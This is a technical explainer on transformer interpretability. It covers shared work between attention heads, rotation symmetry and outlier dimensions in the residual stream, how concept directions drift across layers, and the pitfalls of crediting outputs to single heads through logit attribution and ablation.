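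The last two rows show the idea behind effective subspace attention, a measure the study introduces. It combines the heads' attention patterns with what their OV circuits send to one part of the stream to show how much each earlier token contributes to that part, however the heads divide the work. According to the study, this can reveal a precise computation even when the individual attention patterns are unreadable.

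This example has only two jobs and two heads, so it is not attention superposition in the strict sense. Still, both heads are polysemantic, both jobs are distributed, and looking at either head alone would be misleading. Individual heads can therefore be hard to interpret even when there are enough heads for every job.

### What would count as a confirmed case?

Jermyn and colleagues ended their report more confident that models use attention superposition, both within and across layers. In 2026, Luger and colleagues still suspected that some attention jobs were spread across heads, but said they had no confirmed example. Several people, including Jermyn and Luger, worked on both papers. The two statements are compatible because the transcoder comparison averages over many features, which can be evidence that heads share work without identifying any particular shared job.

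Luger and colleagues want to see a real model with one specific behaviour that is hard to interpret from any single head but becomes clear when several heads are viewed together. The heads that help Claude Haiku 3.5 predict line breaks do not qualify because, although they implement a complex behaviour together, each head also makes sense individually.

They would also welcome an example of a feature hidden in the weak activity of many heads, each of which seems to have a different, understandable job when strongly active. Researchers have found a Hebrew feature like this in an MLP. The "track" completion is a simple version, because each head raises "track" only slightly while strongly affecting "mind" and "bay".

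The previous-token rule in Bushnaq and colleagues' model probably does not meet this standard either. They showed by intervention that several heads share the rule, but a plot of head 1's average attention already shows that it attends to the previous token. The heads in the artificial-process study can be unreadable individually and clear together, but those models were not trained on language.

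A case that met Luger and colleagues' requirement might still not be attention superposition in the strict sense. The two-process example would meet it if it were found in a real language model, but that example has no more jobs than heads. To prove the strict version, researchers would also have to count the layer's jobs, and that count can depend heavily on the description, as the skip-trigram models show.

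Sharing jobs between heads would also complicate the proposed test of splitting the line-width head into three. Luger and colleagues expect its three jobs to belong to separate attentional features, but they note that each feature might be spread over several heads. If so, three new heads could together reproduce the original head perfectly, with each performing only part of a job.

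## Do the coordinates of the residual stream mean anything?

Attention heads pass on their results through the residual stream, but the architecture gives no reason to expect each coordinate of the stream to have a fixed meaning. Fixed meanings would make heads much easier to explain. For example, any head that wrote to coordinate 300 might always add information about plural nouns. A few coordinates do stand out in trained models, probably because of the training method.

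### Rotating the stream

Rotating the whole stream need not change anything the model computes, as Elhage and colleagues pointed out, and this symmetry takes only a few lines to derive. Let R be any rotation matrix, and let Rᵀ be its transpose, which undoes the rotation. Now change the model's weights in two ways:

- Put R in front of every matrix that writes to the stream. The embedding W_E becomes R W_E, for example, and a head's output matrix W_O becomes R W_O.
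- Put Rᵀ after every matrix that reads from the stream. A head's W_V becomes W_V Rᵀ, and its W_Q and W_K, the unembedding W_U and the MLP's input matrix change in the same way.

The stream now starts as Rx instead of x. The first layer's heads compute W_V Rᵀ R x = W_V x, so their values are the same as before, as are their queries, keys and attention patterns. Each head's output is the old output multiplied by R, and so is the sum of the outputs, so the next layer also receives the old stream multiplied by R. The same argument applies at every later layer. At the end, if x is the old final stream, the logits are W_U Rᵀ R x = W_U x, so the model's predictions are the same even though every number in the stream may have changed.

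Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions, an early head writes the vector (1, 0), and a later head reads along (1, 0). The later head receives their dot product, 1. If we rotate both vectors by 45 degrees, each becomes about (0.71, 0.71), and the dot product is 0.5 + 0.5, which is still 1. The signal seems to sit in the first coordinate before the rotation but is spread equally over both afterward.

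Researchers therefore say that the architecture gives the residual stream no privileged basis, meaning that no set of axes is special. MLP neurons do have a privileged basis because the MLP applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so rotating the neurons before this step would change the result.

Without normalisation, any invertible matrix M could replace R, with M⁻¹ in place of Rᵀ. Such a matrix can push two perpendicular directions close together, so the angle between two features would be as arbitrary as their coordinates. Most models, however, rescale the stream vector to a standard length before each layer reads it. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) shows that with RMSNorm, a common method that only rescales, the only freedom left is to rotate, reflect or uniformly scale the stream. These changes preserve angles, so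 the angles between directions are properties of such a model even though the coordinates are still arbitrary.

LayerNorm, which GPT-2 uses, also subtracts the average of the coordinates. As *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (2024) explains, this confines the normalised vectors to the space perpendicular to the direction in which all coordinates are equal. Rotations that keep this direction fixed still leave the model's output unchanged, provided the weights are adjusted to match.

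### The same freedom inside a head

A head's short value vectors also have arbitrary coordinates. Let M be any invertible matrix of the head's dimension, and replace W_V with M W_V and W_O with W_O M⁻¹. The value vectors change, but the OV circuit does not:

(W_O M⁻¹)(M W_V) = W_O W_V

Similarly, replacing W_K with M W_K and W_Q with (M⁻¹)ᵀ W_Q leaves the QK circuit unchanged. According to *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026), these changes and reordering the heads are the only ways to alter a standard attention layer's weights without altering its function, apart from rare special cases.

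This is why W_OV and W_QK are safer to study than value vectors, queries or keys. Two heads that do exactly the same thing can have different value vectors, but they have the same W_OV. The entries of W_OV still depend on the stream's coordinates, since rotating the stream turns it into R W_OV Rᵀ, but its singular values stay the same. The token-to-token table that Elhelo and Geva compute, W_U W_OV W_E, doesn't depend on the stream's coordinates at all, because each R cancels with an Rᵀ.

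Rotary position encoding, which many current models use, leaves less freedom in the QK circuit. It groups the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and turns each pair at its own speed as the position increases. The score between positions m and n becomes

x_mᵀ W_Qᵀ Θ_(n−m) W_K x_n

where the rotation Θ depends only on the distance between the tokens. M and M⁻¹ now have Θ between them, so they cancel only if M commutes with it. Tran and colleagues show that this leaves one rotation and one change of scale within each pair. In a head of dimension 128, the number of free choices falls from 16,384 to 128. The pairs are therefore special, and the head in effect has a different QK matrix for each distance.

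The value vectors can still be transformed freely. However, *GaugeQuant* (2026) points out that heads that share the same values must also share the same rotation.

### Coordinates that stand out anyway

*BERT Busters* (2021) reported that disabling a few outlier dimensions in six models of the BERT family significantly disrupted performance, even though this changed less than 0.0001 per cent of the parameters. This is unexpected if all axes are equally good, because training should then not favour the ones in which the model stores its numbers.

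Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) asked in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* why such outliers line up with single coordinates. If the axes were arbitrary, a large feature should spread over all d of them, contributing about 1/√d of its size to each, or less than 3 per cent in the 1,280-dimensional stream they studied. But in their 200-million-parameter model, a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates whose absolute value exceeded 6, far above the usual range, at some point in the test text.

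To avoid relying on a threshold, they also measured kurtosis, which is high when a few values are much larger than the rest. It is the average fourth power of the values' distances from their mean, divided by the square of their variance, and it equals 3 for a normal distribution. The coordinates of a random direction in a high-dimensional space are close to normally distributed, and so are those of a sum of such directions, so a stream with no special axes should have a kurtosis of about 3. But if 1,279 coordinates follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a single outlier is 20, the kurtosis is about 74.

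The model's stream scored far above 3. When the researchers randomly rotated the same vectors, the score fell to almost exactly 3, as the argument predicts.

They then tested two possible causes. The first was LayerNorm, which treats the axes slightly differently from other directions. They replaced it with a version that treats all directions the same, and the new model performed just as well, with outliers that were, if anything, more extreme. The second possible cause was numerical precision, since computers lose accuracy when they add numbers of very different sizes. But randomly rotating the trained model's weights barely affected its loss.

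Rounding errors might still have mattered during training, so they trained two more models with fixed random rotations between the layers and the stream. One used the same rotation everywhere, and the other used a different one for each read and write. Both performed as well as the original, and in both the stream's kurtosis was almost exactly 3.

The outliers reappeared in the coordinates that the layers used for their calculations when the layers shared a rotation, but only small traces remained there when the rotations were separate. The outliers therefore seem to arise when many layers work in the same coordinates, and a model can work without them. Elhage and colleagues tentatively attributed them to Adam, the optimizer used to train the models.

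### How Adam depends on the axes

An optimizer adjusts the weights using the gradient, which measures how the loss changes with each weight. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) multiplies the whole gradient by one step size. Adam gives each weight its own step size, based on how large that weight's gradients have recently been.

Suppose a model has two weights and the first gradient is (1, 0.2). Ignoring the minus sign, SGD moves along (1, 0.2), while Adam divides each entry by its own size and moves along (1, 1). If we rotate the axes so that the gradient becomes (0.57, 0.85), SGD takes the same step as before, expressed in the new coordinates. Adam again moves along (1, 1), but this is (1.41, 0) in the original coordinates. The original and rotated models therefore compute different functions after one step of Adam, even though they computed the same function before it.

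Later experiments support the claim that Adam causes the outliers. In *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus trained the same 12-million-parameter model with Adam and with SGD. The model's kurtosis rose to more than 100 above the normal value of 3 with Adam, but stayed at about 3 with SGD. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. They did not establish how Adam's dependence on the axes produces outliers.

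Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, found a kurtosis of 140 in a GPT-2 model trained with Adam and about 3 in one trained with SGD. The SGD model was worse at predicting text, which makes this comparison less convincing on its own. But they also built a version of Adam that keeps its statistics in randomly rotated coordinates, and this removed the outliers without harming performance. Changing the softmax so that heads could attend to nothing removed the attention sinks but not the outliers, so the two need separate explanations.

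Adam is probably not the only cause. In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, He, Noci and colleagues (2024) found outliers with every type of normalisation they tried. When they removed the normalisation layers and made other changes to keep training stable, outliers shrank greatly even with Adam. At seven billion parameters, average kurtosis (which has a minimum of 1 in their version) exceeded 600 in a standard model but peaked below 10 in the altered one. Switching the optimizer to SOAP, which runs Adam in rotated coordinates that adapt during training, also helped. It cut kurtosis from 61.4 to 5.1 in a 125-million-parameter model with ordinary normalisation.

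These results fit the earlier LayerNorm test. Normalisation that treats all directions equally can't determine which axes get the outliers, but it may help the outliers grow once Adam has favoured some axes.

Zhang, Maes and colleagues (2025) report in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* that Adam trains transformers less well when their parameter space is randomly rotated. This need not conflict with the rotated models that performed normally, because rotating the stream is only a special case of rotating the parameters. Adam could benefit from some of a model's axes without benefiting from the stream's.

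The outliers may still mean something. A model can learn to depend on coordinates that it could have done without, which would explain the damage in *BERT Busters*. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) notes that the size of the outliers correlates strongly with how often a token occurred in training. Kaul and colleagues, however, suspect that the outliers do not represent anything in the text, because the same coordinates stand out whatever the input. Even if some outliers have a meaning, they make up only 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates, so most of the stream would remain unexplained.

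Adam also affects the axes inside a head. In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Singh (2026) trained pairs of small transformers to add numbers modulo 47. The second model in each pair started as a copy of the first, but with each head's W_Q and W_K rotated together at random, so both models initially computed the same function. They then saw the same data in the same order. The models remained equivalent under SGD, apart from rounding errors, but diverged at the first step under Adam. By the end of training with Adam, the difference between their QK circuits was 56 per cent of the circuits' size. W_QK is still the right object to study in a finished model, but the W_QK a head learns can depend on coordinates that don't affect what the model computes.

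### Training runs that differ by a rotation

If most axes are arbitrary, two training runs could learn much the same features but store them along different directions. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) tested this on nine versions of Pythia-70m, a small language model with a 512-dimensional stream. The versions differed in their random seeds. McCann trained an SAE on one model, used it to reconstruct another model's activations, and measured the explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average.

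McCann then found the single rotation that best matched one model's activations to the other's, and ran the SAE again on the rotated activations. McCann also used this test to compare earlier and later checkpoints of the same training run, in Pythia and in a much smaller model that tracks nested brackets.

| Models compared | Explained variance without rotation | With rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m, different seeds, seven places in the stream | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
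| Pythia-70m, steps 3,000 and 143,000, layer 3 | −0.86 | 0.73 |
| Bracket model, steps 30,000 and 58,000 | 0.90 to 0.95 | 0.98 to 0.999 |

The rotations between seeds looked random. Their average distance from no rotation was 31.99, against 32.00 expected for a random rotation in 512 dimensions. They were also no closer to a reordering of the coordinates than expected by chance, although a handful of matching outlier dimensions would barely affect that measure. The rotation between the two Pythia checkpoints was about half as far from no rotation, at 16.81.

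Individual features can match poorly even when explained variance is high. McCann compared how strongly each SAE feature responded at each position in two Pythia models, and rotation raised the average correlation from almost zero to only 0.25–0.44. The checkpoint result for Pythia comes from one pair of checkpoints at one layer, and McCann tested no model with more than 70 million parameters.

McCann also could not align the weights of different runs of the bracket model, even after reordering the heads and neurons as well as rotating the stream. When McCann used one run to predict how much ablating each of ten components would matter in other runs, the predictions had a correlation of only 0.52 to 0.69 with the actual effects. Two models can therefore have similar streams but divide the work between their heads differently.

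Other studies have found approximate rotations between models that differ by more than their random seed. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026), a single rotation correctly matched representations from separately trained English and French models 98 per cent of the time at the best layer. The fit was best in the middle layers.

Murphy and Brostow studied 17 language models from five families, with roughly 1 to 13 billion parameters. For each word, they estimated the direction in the stream that most increases a model's tendency to produce it. They fitted a rotation between two models using 6,000 words, then used it to transfer the directions for 300 other words from one model to the other. In the middle layers, a transferred direction's side effects on other words correlated at 0.78 with those of the receiving model's own direction. The best unrestricted linear map reached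 0.85, so a rotation captures most of the relationship but not all.

### One set of coordinates for every layer

The symmetry allows only one rotation for the whole stream, so the coordinates do not rotate between the layers of a single model. Each layer adds its output to the vector it received, and the sum is correct only if both use the same coordinates. *Transformer models are gauge invariant* shows that giving each layer its own rotation would require adding a rotation to every skip connection, the path that carries the stream past a layer unchanged.

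Standard transformers have no such rotations. If a head in layer 4 writes (1, 0), that contribution is still (1, 0) when it reaches layer 10, although the layers in between may have added other vectors to it. So the symmetry is no reason to expect a direction's meaning to change with depth. The meaning could still change if the trained layers use the direction differently.

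## Does a direction in the residual stream keep its meaning from layer to layer?

A vector that a head adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it. The direction that best represents a concept can still rotate substantially between early and late layers, because later layers add their own vectors to the stream. Researchers have often measured how far such directions rotate, but have less often checked whether the original signal survives for a later head to read.

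### Why content should persist

Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so a vector written by an earlier layer remains part of the sum. Induction depends on this because the induction head reads what a previous-token head wrote in an earlier layer.

Later layers can still change what a component reads from a direction. They can add noise by writing unrelated content along the same direction, or write the opposite of the old content, as the copy-suppression head in GPT-2 Small does. They can increase the norm of the whole stream, so that the old content makes up a smaller share of it after normalisation. They can also copy the information to a different direction, and later heads may read that copy instead.

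### A direction can turn without losing its signal

To find a concept's direction at some layer, researchers often average the stream over texts that express the concept and subtract its average over texts that don't. Suppose the stream has two dimensions and, whenever the concept is present, an early head writes (1, 0), a later layer adds (0, 2), and a still later layer adds (−1, 0).

| Step | Measured concept direction | Turn since the last step | Signal in the first coordinate |
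|---|---|---|---|
| Early head writes (1, 0) | (1, 0) | – | 1 |
| Later layer adds (0, 2) | (1, 2) | 63° | 1 |
| Further layer adds (−1, 0) | (0, 2) | 27° | 0 |

The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles, but it doesn't show whether a head can still read a signal. The second step changes (1, 0) to (1, 2), and the cosine between them is only 0.45, yet a head that reads the first coordinate still receives 1. The third step turns the direction less than half as far but removes the signal that head reads completely.

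*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) relies on the same fact when comparing related models. Its linear probes detect a property by measuring how far the stream extends along one direction, so any movement at right angles to that direction leaves the probe's score unchanged.

Normalisation weakens the old signal a little because it rescales the stream before the reader receives it. Suppose the rest of the stream has length 10 and is at right angles to both coordinates. The second step turns the concept's direction by 63 degrees, but it increases the stream's total length only from √101 to √105, so the rescaled signal falls by about 2 per cent, from 0.0995 to 0.0976.

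### The stream gets longer

The loss from rescaling can be much larger over many layers. Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, found that the stream's length in GPT-2 XL grows by about 4.5 per cent per layer between layers 5 and 41. This compounds to a factor of 4.9 over 36 layers, so a vector that stays unchanged from layer 5 onward has about a fifth of its original strength after normalisation at layer 41.

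The invented bracket head gave the opening bracket a score of 8 and 99.7 per cent of its attention. If the bracket's key signal shrank to a fifth of its strength, the score would fall to about 1.6 and the share to 33 per cent. Later heads could compensate with larger reading weights, but Heimersheim and Turner cite an earlier analysis which found that reading weights stay about the same size with depth, while writing weights grow.

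They suggest that models use this growth to reduce old content's share of the stream. To erase an old vector exactly, a layer would have to write its negative at the right size, which is hard because the layer receives only the rescaled stream. Making new content 4.5 per cent larger is much easier. The measurements don't test this explanation directly. In some models from the research group EleutherAI, the stream instead gets shorter over some of the layers, perhaps because those models can predict its length well enough to cancel old content.

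### Reading early layers with the final vocabulary

If directions kept one meaning at every depth, the unembedding matrix W_U could decode the stream at any layer into token predictions. In 2020, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist tried this on GPT-2 with a method called the logit lens, which normalises the stream at each intermediate layer and multiplies it by W_U. The resulting predictions moved fairly steadily towards the model's final answer.

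The logit lens works much less well on some other models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) shows a passage on which it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top prediction was often the input token in more than half of the layers. This last failure may be a sign of persistence, since the token's embedding enters the stream first and could still be the strongest content that W_U picks up.

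Belrose and colleagues' alternative, the tuned lens, first applies a learned translation to x_ℓ, the stream vector at layer ℓ:

TunedLens(x_ℓ) = LogitLens(A_ℓ x_ℓ + b_ℓ)

The tuned lens has a translator for each layer ℓ, made up of a matrix A_ℓ and a vector b_ℓ. Each translator was trained to match the model's final predictions while the model itself was kept fixed. The tuned lens predicted text better than the logit lens in models with up to 20 billion parameters. A translator trained for one layer usually worked only slightly worse on nearby layers. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that several later methods use the same kind of correction, and attributes the logit lens's limits to representational drift.

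But the old directions can keep their meaning even when a translator is needed. Suppose W_U reads only the second coordinate in the worked example. After the first step, the stream is (1, 0), so the logit lens shows nothing. A tuned lens would learn to map the first coordinate to the second, because a later layer will add (0, 2). The translator would then correctly predict the model's output, while the first coordinate still carried the same signal.

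### How far do concept directions turn?

Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, measured directions for 17 concepts, such as negation, sentiment and deception, in 29 models. Each concept had about 250 pairs of sentences, with only one sentence in each pair expressing the concept. The direction at each layer was the difference between the two sets' average residual stream vectors at the last token. Henry also divided each model's depth into regions, each around a layer where the two sets were especially easy to separate. Henry's companion paper, *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026), describes this method.

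The cosine between the directions at the start and end of a region averaged 0.285, an angle of about 73 degrees, and was below 0.1 in 15.4 per cent of the 493 combinations of concept and model.

Noise probably explains only a small part of this. For seven of the models, Henry split the sentence pairs in half and estimated each direction from both halves at the same layer. The two estimates had an average cosine of 0.970. However, this check used the layers where the concept was clearest, and directions at the start of a region are harder to estimate. The 0.285 average also depends on where the boundaries fall, because a direction can turn further in a longer region. Weighting every region equally, instead of every combination of concept and model, raises the average to 0.342.

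This work is by one independent researcher, and its second version withdrew several claims made in the first. Even if the figure is right, most of the old representation may remain. If later layers left the old vector alone and added something at right angles to it that was 3.4 times as long, the cosine would also be about 0.28. A cosine of 0.285 is also well above chance, since two random directions in GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.03. Henry did not measure whether the direction at the end of a region lasts until the model's output.

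The relations between concepts may be more stable across layers than their directions. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) studied steering directions, which experimenters add to the stream to change a model's behaviour, in models with 28 to 34 layers. Most of these directions rotated with depth, but they rotated together, so the pattern of similarities between them was present at every layer. One direction, based on a risk-related persona, still had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.5 with itself 14 to 16 layers away. Henry's companion paper cites a similar finding by Sofroniew and colleagues that the geometry of 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 was stable from the early-middle to the late layers.

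The layer where a concept is easiest to read can also differ from the layer where it is easiest to influence. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict which tasks a model would choose. In Gemma-3-27B, the probes generalised best at layer 32, but adding a probe's direction to the stream changed the model's choices most at layer 23, with the effect concentrated in layers 17 to 26.

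### Turning by addition

*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) examines why many directions turn together. Oskin trained nine 12-layer models of about GPT-2 Small's size and analysed the five that trained successfully. From one layer to the next, the whole set of concept directions turned by about 29 degrees. A single rotation, fitted to ordinary stream vectors without using the concepts, predicted the concept directions in the next layer with an R² of 0.93, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.76 when assuming that the directions did not move.

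Small turns like these accumulate. The cosine of 29 degrees is 0.87, and nine such turns, each towards a new direction, would reduce the cosine between the first and last directions to 0.30. A concept's direction can therefore look fairly stable between neighbouring layers but change greatly across most of a model.

A layer can produce a rotation of this kind without disturbing the old signal. Oskin approximates what a layer adds as a matrix A times the stream, so the layer replaces x with (I + A)x. The measured rotation is the one closest to I + A. In the worked example, the layer that adds (0, 2) changes any vector (a, b) into (a, b + 2a). If the stream varies equally in both directions, the best-fitting rotation is 45 degrees, even though the layer leaves the first coordinate unchanged.

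Oskin also found that the model's answer comes mainly from new content added to the stream. Between layers 8 and 11, the best-fitting rotation explained only 38 per cent of the change in the stream vectors, which also became 1.74 times as long. On average, the final prediction did not rank first under the logit lens and stay there until layer 9.2. These results come from small models trained by a single researcher, and four of the nine training runs failed, so they may not hold for large models.

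### Why neighbouring layers look alike

Individual coordinates seem much more stable than concept directions. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, ran 1,000 passages from Wikipedia through Llama 3.1 8B and recorded all 4,096 coordinates at the last token, before every attention layer and every MLP. They then correlated each coordinate's values across the passages at one recording point with its values at the next. The correlations were typically above 0.8 even in the earliest layers, and they rose with depth.

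This is good evidence that each attention layer or MLP changes the stream only moderately. It is compatible with concept directions turning, because each step adds to a coordinate's old value, and the old and new values correlate strongly unless the addition is large. The correlation can also fall quickly over several layers. If the correlation across each step is 0.9 and each addition is unrelated to earlier values, the correlation after ten steps, or five layers, is about 0.35.

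Fernando and Guitchounts also noticed that coordinates tend to keep the same sign through the model. But they saw this in averages over all the passages, so it could reflect a constant offset that carries no information about the text.

Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, tested whether features persist across layers by training a single SAE on the stream vectors from every layer of a model, so that a direction counts as the same feature wherever it occurs. They expected features to become active at some layer and stay active. Neighbouring layers had similar stream vectors, especially in larger models, but for any one token a feature was often active at only one layer, and that layer varied from token to token. Applying the tuned lens's translations first did not clearly make features stay active across more layers.

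The SAE may have contributed to this result because it kept only the strongest features for each vector (32 in the main experiments). It could drop a feature when newer content made other features stronger, even if the dropped feature's signal was still in the stream.

### Matching features across layers

Another approach is to train a separate SAE for each layer and look for corresponding features. Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, did this for the 26 layers of a Gemma 2 model. They paired features with similar directions, after adjusting for the stream's growing length, and had a language model judge whether the paired features' descriptions meant the same thing. Almost no pairs matched in meaning in the early layers. More matched after about the tenth layer, where features persisted over several layers.

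The method has to pair every feature with another, even if it has no real counterpart. The failures in the early layers may also be due more to the SAEs than to the model, since the number of features active at once varied widely between the SAEs for those layers. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) cites this work as showing that most features in the stream stay relatively unchanged, which fits the later layers better than the early ones.

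Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, compared only the directions of features, counting two features as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.3. They too found the biggest change near the start.

| Layers compared | GPT-2 Small | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 87% of features had no match | 83% had no match |
| 1 and 2 | 16% had no match | 52% had no match |
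| Later neighbours | 60–70% of features persisted | Fewer than 5% had no match |

A cosine of 0.3 is a loose standard. Henry's average of 0.285 almost meets it, so the same result could be reported as persistence in one study and rotation in another. But the strongest matches tended to keep their meaning. The similarity between the descriptions in these pairs averaged 0.68 in GPT-2 Small, compared with 0.16 for other pairs, and 0.61 in Gemma-2-2B, compared with 0.32.

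Matching features across layers by direction misses any feature that the model re-encodes in a different direction. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, avoided this problem with a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that gives each feature one activation for all layers but a separate direction at each. Features at different layers then count as the same if they are active on the same text, even if their directions differ. In an 18-layer model, most features were strongest at one layer and often faded gradually on either side of it. Their directions were much more stable than chance would predict but still drifted substantially, even across layers where the feature stayed strong. A few features persisted through the whole model while their directions changed rapidly.

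Lindsey and colleagues found a possible explanation for this when they compared the features in the stream entering an MLP with those in the MLP's output. Many features appeared in both, but their input and output directions were only weakly related. The MLP seems to write these features again in new directions, like the layer that adds (0, 2), while the old copies remain in the stream. Lindsey and colleagues describe all of these results as preliminary.

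A crosscoder can also make features look more widely spread than the evidence justifies. In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) trained crosscoders on eight middle layers of four models with up to two billion parameters. Judged by the lengths of its directions, the average feature was spread over more than seven of the eight layers. But setting each layer's input to zero in turn showed that the feature's activation depended on only about two layers. The feature may still have been present in the other six, since two layers may be enough to detect something that all eight contain.

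### What "no fixed meaning" can fairly claim

Because a standard transformer has skip connections, the residual stream's coordinates do not shift between layers. There is also little evidence that a head's output has usually disappeared from the stream a few layers later. Researchers could test this by fitting a probe to one head's output, freezing it and applying it to every later layer. Belrose and colleagues ran a fairly similar test when they applied translators trained on one layer to other layers, and the translators still worked on nearby layers. However, these translators decode the model's overall prediction rather than one head's contribution.

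The evidence does support the narrower claim that the best direction for identifying a concept depends on the layer. This direction changes abruptly near the start of some models and more gradually afterwards, and it usually keeps some of its earlier orientation. A direction found at one layer may therefore work well at the next layer but poorly ten layers later.

A direction's meaning may change between layers, which limits what we can learn from a head's weights alone. If we copied a W_QK matrix from layer 5 to layer 25, it would read the same directions, but the features along them might be different. To describe what a head reads, researchers need to measure the features at that head's input.

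Even then, a late head that responds to a concept could be reading an early head's original vector, a copy that an MLP wrote along a new direction, or both. Subtracting the early head's vector from the late head's input, but not from the MLP's, would help separate these cases because the MLP would still write its copy.

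## What goes wrong when an output is credited to one head?

Researchers usually measure a head's contribution to a prediction in one of two ways. Direct logit attribution measures how much the head's output contributes directly to a token's logit, while ablation measures how much the prediction changes without the head. The results can differ widely because later components read the head's output and may pass it on, cancel it or make up for its absence. If the head performs several functions, neither measure shows which of them mattered.

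### Dividing a logit among components

The final residual stream vector r is the sum of the embedding and everything that heads and MLPs wrote at that position. If c_i is the output of component i, then apart from a constant, the logit of token t is

logit_t = w_t · r / σ = Σ_i w_t · c_i / σ

Here w_t is the token's row of the unembedding matrix, adjusted for the fixed weights of the last normalisation layer, and σ is the number by which that layer divides the stream. Direct logit attribution credits component i with its own term, w_t · c_i / σ. One run of the model is enough to credit every head. Researchers often apply the method to the difference between two tokens' logits, because raising all logits equally does not change the probabilities.

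The method holds σ at its value from the actual run, an approximation that *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) states. But σ depends on the whole stream, so removing a component would change it. Suppose normalisation divides the stream by its length, the final stream is (6, 8), with length 10, and w_t is (10, 0). The token's logit is 60/10, or 6, and a head that wrote (3, 0) gets credit for 30/10, or 3. Without the head's vector, the stream is (3, 8), its length is about 8.5, and the logit is about 3.5. The logit falls by only about 2.5 because the rest of the stream is now divided by a smaller length.

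In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured this error for the heads of GPT-2 Small on 1,000 passages. They subtracted each head's output from the final stream, normalised again and recorded the change in the correct token's logit. On average, attribution differed from this change by 49 per cent of the change's average size. Fine-tuning the model to work with a constant in place of σ removed the error and made the model only slightly worse at predicting text.

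Errors in the size of attributions do not necessarily change which components look important. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) repeated its attributions with a method that normalises the residual stream again after each change, and the results differed only in magnitude.

Ablating a head also changes the normalisation scale σ, which can make the results hard to interpret. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) set the output of a last-layer head in Pythia-160M to zero. No later head or MLP could compensate, yet the correct token's logit sometimes rose, even when the head had contributed positively to it. Removing the head's output had reduced the norm of the residual stream, so normalisation divided by a smaller σ and amplified everything that remained.

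### What direct attribution leaves out

Direct attribution gives a head no credit for what it does through later components, which is a bigger limitation than the treatment of σ. In the induction mechanism, for example, the previous-token head writes "the previous token was Mrs" at the position of "D", and the induction head uses that record to find "D" from the new "Mrs". The sum above covers only vectors written at the new "Mrs", where the model makes its prediction, so the previous-token head gets no credit for the record at "D", although induction fails without that head.

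A head can also add a lot to the correct answer's logit without being important to the answer. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) tested models on finding a relevant fact in a long text. Some heads added a lot to the correct answer's logit, but mostly by copying from places other than the fact. Ablating them harmed the answers no more than ablating random heads did. Ablating heads whose contributions came from the fact itself harmed the answers severely, although those contributions were no larger.

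The unembedding matrix is also a poor guide to what one middle-layer component passes to another. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) compared what components wrote with what later components read from them. Describing the written vectors with the unembedding gave a correlation of −0.02. Describing both sides by how tokens appear in the stream at the later component's layer raised it to 0.28, which is still weak but beat a random control in 76 per cent of cases.

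### When a later head erases the output

Suppose head A adds 3 to a token's logit. A later head, B, reads what A wrote and subtracts 2. If B writes nothing when A is absent, the two heads have these effects:

| Heads left in place | A's contribution | B's contribution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | +3 | −2 | +1 |
| B only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | +3 | 0 | +3 |

Attribution credits A with 3 and B with −2. Removing B raises the logit by 2, as its credit predicts, but removing A lowers the logit by only 1, because B then has nothing to erase. The two credits correctly add up to 1, so the attribution alone doesn't show the problem.

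The effect of removing A depends on why B subtracts 2. Rushing and Nanda use the term "erasure" only if the earlier component causes the later one's negative contribution. If something else in the text triggers both heads, B will still subtract 2 when A is removed, and the logit will fall by the full 3. The attributions are the same in both cases, so researchers have to intervene to tell them apart.

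Elhage and colleagues suspected in 2021 that some components erase old content to make room in the stream. They noted that halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier MLPs have about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. They saw hints of this "memory management" in neurons that write almost the opposite of what they read, and in heads that attend mainly to the current token and have OV circuits with large negative eigenvalues. Such heads could read a vector at that token and write back its negative. They cautioned that these components might delete information only under certain conditions.

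Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a concrete case in GELU-4L, a language model with four layers of eight heads. To track how much of a head's output b remains in a later stream vector a, they computed

a · b / ‖b‖²

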